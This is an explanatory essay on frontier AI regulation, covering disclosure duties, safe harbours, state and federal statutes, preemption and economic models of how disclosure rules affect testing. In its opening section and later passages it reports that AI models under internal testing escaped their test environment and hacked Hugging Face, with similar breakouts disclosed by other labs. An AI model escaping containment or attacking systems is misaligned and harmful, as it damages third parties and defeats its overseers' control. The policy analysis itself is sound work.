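# Disclosure duties and safe harbours for frontier AI developers: how to combine them in one law

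## The two tools and the laws that use them

Disclosure duties and safe harbours are two legal tools for governing the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. A disclosure duty obliges a company to tell the public or an authority how it plans to control its models' risks, what its tests found, or that something has gone wrong. A safe harbour protects a company from punishment or liability for conduct that meets stated conditions. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted disclosure duties for these companies. Other lawmakers, and much of the industry, want exemptions, waivers or legal shields so that developers can experiment quickly. A government that wants both has to fit them into one law, which is awkward because the facts a company must disclose are often the same facts that a prosecutor or a plaintiff could use against it.

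### What the developer knows

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can support many applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. It is hard to prove in court that a model is among the most capable, so the US laws use the amount of computation in training instead. They define a frontier developer as a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), and they place heavier duties on developers that also have large revenues.

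A frontier AI developer learns about a model's failures earlier than anyone else and in more detail. It chooses the training data, tests the model before release and decides which results to publish. It can also run versions of the model with few or no safeguards, which customers never see. Its engineers may use the model well before the public does, which the laws call internal use. After release, the company can look at cases across many customers, while each customer sees only its own. A regulator has little of this information unless the company provides it. A rival that trains similar models in similar ways cannot tell whether its own system shares a fault found in the company's.

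In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. None of these events triggered California's reporting duty, and the public learned of them because the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face's chief executive responded by calling for a law requiring AI firms to disclose such attacks.

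### Three forms of disclosure duty

The frontier laws impose three kinds of disclosure duty. First, a large developer must publish on its website a safety framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces the most serious risks of its models. Second, when it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes test results and describes the model's uses and limits. Third, developers must send an incident report to a public authority within a set time after a defined failure, though the public may never see it.

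These laws cover a narrow range of harms. In the US statutes, catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California) or of more than $1 billion in damage from one incident. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not, can easily fall outside a duty defined by mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet its reporting threshold.

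The disclosure duties make a company's own promises legally binding once it publishes them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published framework, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

### Four meanings of "safe harbour"

Lawmakers and lobbyists use "safe harbour" for at least four different things, and a clause that grants one of them does not grant the others.

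Report protection limits who may see a company's notice of a failure, or who may use it against the company. For example, if a nurse records a mistaken dose in a hospital's confidential error system, the patient's lawyer generally cannot demand that entry as evidence, but the patient can still sue over the dose. California's SB 53 gives AI incident reports a limited form of this protection. According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, the law exempts these reports from the state's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain one by filing a request. That exemption alone does not keep a report out of a prosecution or a lawsuit.

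An exemption for experiments lifts a rule during a limited trial. For example, a learner driver may drive on public roads before passing the test, for a limited period and with a supervisor in the next seat. A regulatory sandbox applies the same idea to products. A company tests a product under supervision for a set time, while the authority waives or relaxes some of its rules.

A liability shield blocks private lawsuits, usually on the condition that the company does something in return. Under US copyright law, a video site that promptly removes a pirated film when the owner complains generally owes no damages for its user's upload. The AI proposals would shield developers that disclose enough, or that satisfy an independent verification organisation, which is a licensed private body that assesses a developer's safety practices.

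Safe harbours can protect outside testers, whom the developer may not know. Many companies promise not to sue security researchers who probe their websites under published rules and report the flaws they find. Bommasani and colleagues want safe harbours for third-party evaluators of AI models, who can otherwise lose their accounts or face legal threats for tests that the terms of use forbid.

Illinois uses the phrase in another sense. According to National Law Review, its statute contains a limited "safe harbor" for statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. This is a defence against a charge of misleading the public about risk or compliance, but it would not cover an experiment or stop a private suit over an injury. A drafter does better to state whom the clause protects, for which act and from which consequence, and to use the phrase only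 in the heading.

### How the law came to favour disclosure

California's first attempt went well beyond disclosure. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to test the most powerful models for potential harm. Myrow reported for NPR in late summer 2024, in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, that the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have let the state's Attorney General sue if someone used the technology to hurt people. It would also have required a "kill switch" to shut a model down completely and placed obligations on companies that supply computing power. OpenAI, other large technology companies and eight of California's members of Congress opposed it.

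Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, which the California State Assembly quoted in its analysis of the successor bill, he accepted that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences. But he objected that SB 1047 was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

Newsom then asked three scholars to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published the California Report (Bommasani et al.) in June 2025. The report took no side on any bill, but it found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in what outsiders know about how developers acquire data, secure their systems and test models before release, and about what the models do afterwards. It drew the principle of "trust but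 verify" from the history of consumer products and energy, which meant using the companies' expertise while making them publish what they do and having independent people check it. In practice, this called for publication requirements, protection for whistleblowers (employees who report a danger), outside evaluation, and a system for reporting harmful events after release.

Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt the next bill, SB 53, on those recommendations, as his office announced in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September. The "trust" half of the principle fared better in the legislature than the "verify" half. CSIS reports that SB 53 was amended in July to require developers to hire an outside evaluator, but that the final text requires them only to disclose whether they used one. New York's legislators dropped a similar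 duty from their act after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept mandatory audits.

### Where the laws stand in December 2026

| Instrument | Date | In force? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Governor signed on 29 September 2025 | Yes, since January 2026 | State Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports |
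| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Governor signed in December 2025 | Not until 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | Governor signed on 6 July 2026 | Not until 1 January 2027; many duties, audits among them, start in 2028 | State Attorney General alone |
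| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models, with the Code of Practice | Act dates from June 2024 | Yes; duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026 | No; pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee | As introduced: US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in |

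The EU combines a statute, the AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice. A developer can sign the Code and follow it to meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta has declined, and Kodama and Chen note that a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

California does not appear to have amended SB 53 since Newsom signed it, though it now faces considerable pressure to do so, partly from the industry. In August 2026, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked for an amendment covering models still in training or evaluation. The company had fought SB 1047 and withheld support from SB 53 until after it was signed. Two related bills did become law. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

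Newsom went further on 18 November with an expert group's recommendations, set out in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would take over writing the baseline standards from the companies, and independent testers would examine models throughout training and deployment. Developers would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The proposed shutdown power resembles the kill switch that helped to defeat SB 1047. On 16 November the state's Attorney General had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and a breach of the law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported. A developer could therefore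 still be taken to court under general law over an event that it had no duty to report under SB 53.

### Preemption

How long the three state statutes matter will depend on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

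Congress has the power to displace state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have displaced for three years state rules on how companies build AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

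The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, narrowed the subject matter. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on states imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that merely use AI. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the draft, to back the bill. Yet those three areas make up most of the state frontier laws, and the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The word "new" fits badly with that aim, since a state could argue that its existing duties are not new.

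The bill's direction changed after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month. The House committee has not advanced the July bill, which will lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of any version will have to reintroduce it.

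A floor also needs a test for "more protective". Suppose a state requires incident reports within three days but defines incidents narrowly, while the federal law allows fifteen days and defines them broadly. A court would uphold the state law if it compared the deadlines but strike it down if it compared the definitions. The statute has to specify whether courts compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole.

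### Disclosure first or room first

The case for requiring disclosure first is that governments don't yet know enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53's first year, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces evidence for a later, more exact law and meanwhile leaves the design of safeguards to the companies that know the technology. Wiener took this position with SB 53, though he now says Newsom should have signed the stronger bill. The argument depends on someone checking what companies publish. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models grow more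 powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Supporters of leaving room to experiment first argue that rules written before anyone understands the technology mostly produce cost and delay. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, told Myrow that SB 1047 would generate lawyers' fees "without making AI safer", because developers of a general-purpose technology could not know what the law required of them. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers of federal rules, rests on similar reasoning. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, stresses the burden of differing state requirements, above all on smaller businesses. The association estimates that preempting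 state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity and covers state AI laws of every kind. Neither the estimate nor the worry about small firms has much bearing on statutes that reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Ng's point about lawyers is harder to dismiss, because large developers will also ask their lawyers what to test and what to write down once the answers can cost them money.

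## How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Economists have made the worry about lawyers precise. A firm that must disclose whatever it learns about its product has a reason to learn less. They developed the theory for ordinary consumer goods, and a drafter can apply much of it to AI models after checking which assumptions still hold. The theory starts from an argument that a duty to disclose should be unnecessary because buyers will punish firms that stay silent.

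### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a merchant who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds at most 100 apples and that the merchant has counted them. The merchant may withhold information but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a merchant with seven would have written seven and charged more. If the box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty. The merchant therefore does best to print the true number.

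Economists call this process unravelling. The seller with the best product discloses first, to stand apart from the others. The second-best seller is then the best of those still silent and has the same reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst seller stays silent. Grossman showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist, because it depends on buyers' suspicion rather than on competition. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can omit facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism" about whatever the salesman omits, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. If frontier AI worked this way, a law against lying would be enough to bring about full disclosure.

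The argument depends on strong assumptions, and several look doubtful for AI models. Grossman assumed that anyone can easily check the seller's statement after the sale, as they can with the weight of a diamond. He contrasted this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to check. A developer's statement that a model is safe resembles the doctor's claim.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight conditions under which sellers would voluntarily disclose quality. One is that buyers will pay more for any improvement in quality, but a company that buys a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Dranove and Jin also describe markets in which bad news about one product lowers demand for all of them, which is how they explain why every cigarette maker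 was reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others.

Buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence only if they know the seller has tested its product. A firm that has never tested has nothing to disclose, and buyers often cannot distinguish it from a firm that is hiding a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) bases its analysis on this difficulty.

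Suppose that twelve firms each sell a different product, and that each product's expected harm per unit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $90. Nine firms have tested their products and three have not, but buyers cannot tell which are which. Of the nine, six find harm below $60 and disclose it, while three find harm above $60 (on average $75) and stay silent. The six silent firms are then three untested ones with average harm of $45 and three tested ones with average harm of $75, so buyers expect $60 of harm per unit from each. A firm whose test found $75 gains from staying silent, because buyers cannot distinguish it from an untested firm. If buyers knew that all twelve firms had tested, they would expect more harm from the silent ones. The least harmful of those would then gain by disclosing, which would raise the harm buyers expected from the rest and lead more of them to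 disclose.

### What the duty changes

A duty to publish test results gives buyers better information about these twelve firms. Buyers learn which three products are dangerous. They also stop overestimating the risk of the untested products, which they now put at $45 because only firms that have not tested publish nothing.

A duty to disclose test results makes testing less attractive in two ways. A firm that has paid for a test can no longer announce a good result but withhold a bad one. And if a firm never tests, buyers think better of it than they did before the duty. Polinsky and Shavell show that firms will gather less information as a result. Firms still have some reason to test, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a more profitable price. But if demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm gains only half of what the information is worth to society,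 so it tests too little.

Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple rule for predicting which. In their analysis, voluntary disclosure is better when the additional tests it encourages produce enough good news, which firms then share with buyers. But their analysis assumes that firms cannot fix their products, so a test only helps buyers decide what to purchase. Much of the value of testing a frontier model comes from the chance to fix what the test finds, so society loses more when a developer skips a test than this analysis implies.

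Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Buyers can then ignore the risk because they will be compensated, so the duty makes no difference. Under negligence, firms pay only if they were careless. Careful firms pay nothing, so the duty discourages testing as much as it would if firms had no liability.

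Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. In AI, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose the results of stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants thought people without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. These observations show a motive to hide results, but not that a disclosure law has led developers to test less.

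### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw costs $10 million but saves the firm $30 million and other people $100 million. With no duty to disclose, testing is worth 0.2 × ($30 million − $10 million) − $2 million = $2 million to the firm, so it tests.

If the firm must disclose any flaw it finds, and disclosure costs it a further 15, testing is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10 − 15) − 2 = −1 to the firm, so it does not test. Society would have gained 0.2 × (30 + 100 − 10) − 2 = 22 from the test. That sum leaves out the 15 because this example treats it as money that moves from the firm to others, such as fines or sales lost to rivals. If the firm instead spent all of it on lawyers, society's gain would be 19.

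A legislature can restore the test by requiring it, by protecting the report so that disclosure costs less, or by paying for the test.

| Rule | Value of testing to the firm | Does the firm test? | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | +2 | Yes | +22 |
| Duty; disclosure costs 15 | −1 | No | 0 |
| Duty, and the law requires the test | −1 | Yes | +22 |
| Duty; report protection cuts the cost to 8 | +0.4 | Yes | +22 |
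| Duty; a public body pays for the test | +1 | Yes | +22 |

Requiring the test is the most direct remedy. Polinsky and Shavell say that a government that could control testing perfectly should also require disclosure, because the duty to disclose could not then discourage testing. In practice, a firm that loses 1 by testing properly will look for the cheapest test that satisfies the rule. A cursory test that costs 0.5 and finds the flaw only 2% of the time would cut its loss to 0.4. The regulator can specify the test in detail, but firms will then do only what it specifies. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and do not require them to test the durability of the cables.

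Report protection works if it brings the cost of disclosure down to 10 or less. At exactly 10 the firm breaks even. A legislature can limit fines and the use of the report in court, but it cannot stop customers from reacting to what they read, so the protection may also have to keep some of the report confidential.

The protection should cover the report and leave liability for the harm in place. Part of the 30 that the firm saves by fixing the flaw may be damages it would otherwise have paid to people it hurt. If damages make up 15 of the 30, a law that abolished that liability would reduce the firm's saving to 15. Testing would then be worth 0.2 × (15 − 10) − 2 = −1, even if disclosure cost nothing.

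A public body could also get the firm to test by paying slightly more than 1 towards the test. The body would have to check that the firm ran the test in earnest, and it would sometimes pay for tests that the firm would have run anyway.

### When a firm reports what it finds

Under all three remedies, a firm that has found a flaw must still choose whether to report it or hide it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the condition for reporting. The firm reports if *r* ≤ *p* × *s*, where *r* is its loss from reporting, *p* is the chance that the authority would otherwise find out, and *s* is the penalty if it does. Suppose the chance of detection is 10% and the penalty is 90, so the expected penalty for hiding the flaw is 9. A firm that would lose 15 by reporting will hide the flaw, but it will report if report protection reduces that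 loss to 8.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. One exception they mention is a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer may deliberately avoid finding out about a risk by not testing for it, so whoever drafts the law has to consider the decisions to test and to report together.

When a firm decides whether to test, it assumes that it will report or hide any flaw it finds, whichever costs less. If reporting costs 15 and hiding costs 9, the firm tests, fixes the flaw and tells nobody, and testing is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10 − 9) − 2 = +0.2. Suppose the legislature responds by doubling the penalty to 180. Hiding now costs 18, so a firm that found a flaw would report it. But testing is worth −1 again, so the firm does not test, and a flaw it would have repaired in secret goes undiscovered. If the legislature had instead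 kept the penalty at 90 and cut the cost of reporting to 8, the firm would have tested, repaired the flaw and reported it.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm that reports its harmful act pays a reduced fine for that act. If the full fine is 90 and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine for a firm that confesses should be 9 or slightly less, a discount of about 90%. This does not weaken deterrence, because a firm considering the act expects to pay about 9 whether or not it would confess. The authority also saves money, because it has to examine only those who stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often modest even where the chance of punishment is far below 100%, and conclude that larger discounts would lead to more reports.

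Kaplow and Shavell argue that someone who confesses should receive a larger reduction in penalty when the police have little evidence than when they have gathered a lot. For AI incidents, this favours giving the strongest protection to a developer that reports before outsiders know of the failure. Early reports also give others time to limit the damage, a benefit that Kaplow and Shavell mention only in a footnote, with a toxic spill as the example.

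For a frontier developer, a fine may be the smallest part of *r*, because lawsuits, lost customers and a long investigation can cost far more. The expected penalty, *p* × *s*, is small by comparison. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so *p* × *s* for a single violation could not exceed 1 in the units of the worked example, even if the state were certain to find out.

### What one firm's experiment teaches the others

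So far, the worked example covers only the flaw in the firm's own product. Suppose that rivals' models share the flaw, and that disclosure lets the rivals fix it at a net saving to society of 50. If the firm tests and repairs without disclosing, the expected gain is still 22. If it also discloses, the expected gain rises to 22 + 0.2 × 50 = 32. But the extra 10 goes to other people, so the firm has no reason to count it when deciding whether to test.

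Economists call knowledge of this kind a public good, because one firm can use it and leave no less for the others. Firms tend to produce too little of it, since each would rather wait for another to pay. Suppose an experiment costs 5 and its lesson is worth 4 to each of three developers. Together they would gain 7, but a developer that paid for the experiment alone would lose 1. A subsidy slightly above 1 would make the experiment worth running for that developer. The subsidy should depend on publication, because otherwise the public pays for a lesson that one firm keeps to itself.

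Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this problem with two AI firms and two periods. Each firm can release its product in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second. A release reveals whether the product is safe and, because the two products rest on similar technology, gives the rival information about its own. If the products are alike and private testing is imprecise, each firm may wait for the other to go first, and fewer products come out early than would be best for the two firms together. This is when a subsidy for experiments makes sense.

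But the firm that releases first also wins a larger share of the market. If that advantage is strong enough, both firms release early when they would have done better to wait, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. A subsidy for release would then worsen the race. For a given first-mover advantage, the outcome depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. At low risk the firms race, and at somewhat higher risk they wait too long. At very high risk neither releases early, which is also what they would choose if they coordinated.

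In this model, a release is an experiment on the public, and the firm pays for only part of the harm if the product turns out to be unsafe. A drafter who wants to subsidise learning would therefore do better to fund contained tests than early releases. Choi and colleagues describe a related study in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a policy with one stage for experimentation and another for public release. In that study, a tax on harm falls short because the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risk.

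### Where frontier AI differs from the models

Polinsky and Shavell assumed that every firm sells a different product, so that one firm's disclosure would not affect the others. They did this to avoid "a distracting issue", but the effect of disclosure on rivals is central in frontier AI. A developer that discloses a flaw may save its rivals the cost of finding it, which gives each developer another reason to leave the testing to others. The disclosure may also frighten the rivals' customers, in which case the developer that disclosed the flaw loses less business to those rivals.

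Frontier developers are few and are known to test their models, so one that publishes nothing about a standard test will look suspicious to regulators and large customers. But outsiders are unlikely to know whether a developer has searched for a rare failure that appears only after a model has worked unsupervised for days, so silence about that search will raise less suspicion. A disclosure duty will therefore probably discourage unusual tests like this the most, and these are also the hardest for a legislature to require by name.

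Competition can also discourage testing. Suppose the test in the worked example delays a release and loses the firm 3 in sales to faster rivals. The test now costs 5 in all and is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 5 = −1 to the firm even with no duty to disclose, so repealing the duty would not lead the firm to run it. A requirement that every developer run the test could, because a shared delay gives no rival an advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a broader version of this point from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who wrote in July 2026 that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

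Disclosure can also help AI developers avoid a race, a benefit that the product-safety theory leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop, where a disaster would end the profits of both. Each may hold back as long as it can see the other doing the same. If a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so mutual restraint becomes harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that delayed observation can keep a race going indefinitely, though firms' doubts about their rivals' rationality do more damage. These results favour disclosure about models in internal use, but they don't show whether a duty to disclose discourages testing, since Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose only their speed.

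The effect of a disclosure duty depends on what developers must disclose. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. They take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule, though Gan chose the inputs for illustration rather than estimating them. In the model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Safety audits without a speed limit would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. The frontier laws let developers keep their research secret, so they would not produce the slowdown in Gan's model.

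The harm from a frontier model can also exceed everything its developer owns. If the flaw in the worked example would cost other people 1,000 instead of 100, the value of the test to society rises from 22 to 202, but its value to the firm stays the same if the firm could not pay the additional damages. Disclosure then matters even under strict liability, because victims cannot count on compensation. Penalties for hiding a failure are also limited by what the firm owns. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible penalty, which they interpret as the offender's wealth, is at least as great as the harm, and this lets them rule out a solution in which the authority examines everyone. Without that assumption, examining everyone may be the best policy, and there are few enough frontier developers for a government to afford it.

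## Deciding who must publish, and what

A drafter must first decide which companies to cover. In California, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates (companies under common control) had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the text in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Illinois uses the same figure. The EU sets its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, and has no revenue test. The federal FRONTIER Act combines revenue with spending on AI development. Some scholars would drop computing power as a test and cover companies based on what they spend.

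### Three companies under four tests

Three invented companies show how much the choice matters. The incumbent earns $40 billion a year, spends $20 billion of it on AI and has trained several models with more than 10^26 operations each. The laboratory has trained one such model and spends $1.5 billion of its investors' money a year, but has no product or revenue. The adapter earns $8 million a year. It downloaded an open model that another company had trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it (trained it further on its own data) with another 3 × 10^22, one ten-thousandth as many.

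| Test | Incumbent | Laboratory | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | All duties | Light duties only | Probably outside |
| EU: 10^25 operations | All duties | All duties once the model is on the European market | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act: 10^26 operations; higher tiers need revenue and spending | Top tier | Bottom tier | Unclear |
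| Spending above $1 billion a year on advanced AI | Covered | Covered | Outside |

The laboratory has trained a model as powerful as some of the incumbent's, but California would treat it as a frontier developer and not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework. If it released the model, it would have to publish only a short report, without a risk assessment. If it kept the model for its own use, it would not have to publish anything, because the report is due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party.

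The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not close this gap, because its higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, although Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes them as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". A large frontier developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months and had more than $50 million in revenue. The top tier requires $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. The laboratory has spent $4.5 billion in that time and earned nothing, so it stays in the bottom tier. Sales of $17 million a year would be enough to move it up, which gives it a reason to delay selling anything.

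SB 53 adds the computing power of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning, so the adapter's model is itself a frontier model. The adapter avoids the duties only because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used". The FRONTIER Act leaves those words out. A court might well exempt the adapter anyway, but a company with $8 million in revenue should not need a court ruling to know whether it is covered. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines handle the case better. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

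The federal bill also has a drafting error that needs fixing. It defines its terms in numbered paragraphs but cites them by letter, so the definition of a frontier developer refers to a "subsection (l)" that does not exist.

### Computing power or spending

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover companies rather than models. Their sample clause would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to do so in the current one.

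One objection to a training-compute threshold is that computation is a poor guide to danger. No research links 10^26 operations to catastrophic risk, and supporters of that threshold mostly defended it as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models like it also perform better when given more computing time to answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

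Computation is hard to count, too. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and the statute has to say whether the wasted computation counts, and whether computation used to generate artificial training data does. A covered model might also design a more efficient successor that needs too little computation to be covered. If two states answered these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one and not in the other.

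A legislature could instead apply the law to models with specified dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities. A disclosure duty can discourage testing in the same way, but here the effect would come earlier, because a company that never tested would never come under the law.

A spending test also has weaknesses. The sample clause covers research aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and lawyers could argue over that phrase as easily as over a failed training run. A company that learned to train dangerous models cheaply would also fall below the spending threshold.

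Since the two measures miss different companies, a drafter can use both. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations could trigger the basic duties, and either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual AI spending could trigger the heavier ones. The laboratory would then owe the full set of duties. Changing "and" to "or" in the federal bill would go too far, because a developer that had trained one frontier model would count as large with just over $17 million in annual revenue.

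### A size threshold is an exemption

A company below the threshold gets a broader exemption than most sandboxes offer. It doesn't have to apply, nobody supervises it, and the exemption lasts until the company crosses the threshold. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act intend this exemption. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", not on start-ups.

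The case for exempting small companies is strong as long as only rich ones can build dangerous models. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue is easier for outsiders to verify than computation because accountants already audit it.

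The FRONTIER Act gives more power to the official in charge, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the official would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold. The simplest fix would be to let the official lower the thresholds too, with the 180 days' notice that the bill already requires for an increase.

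### What the developer publishes

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models and its handling of incidents. The developer must describe its approach to each subject, but the law sets no minimum for what the approach must achieve. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary write minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment.

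The required contents of a transparency report depend on the developer's size. Every frontier developer that releases a model must publish seven basic facts, including the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to include the risk assessments in its report, but would require only large developers to have the framework under which those assessments take place. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the comparable EU duty is to inform regulators, not the public.

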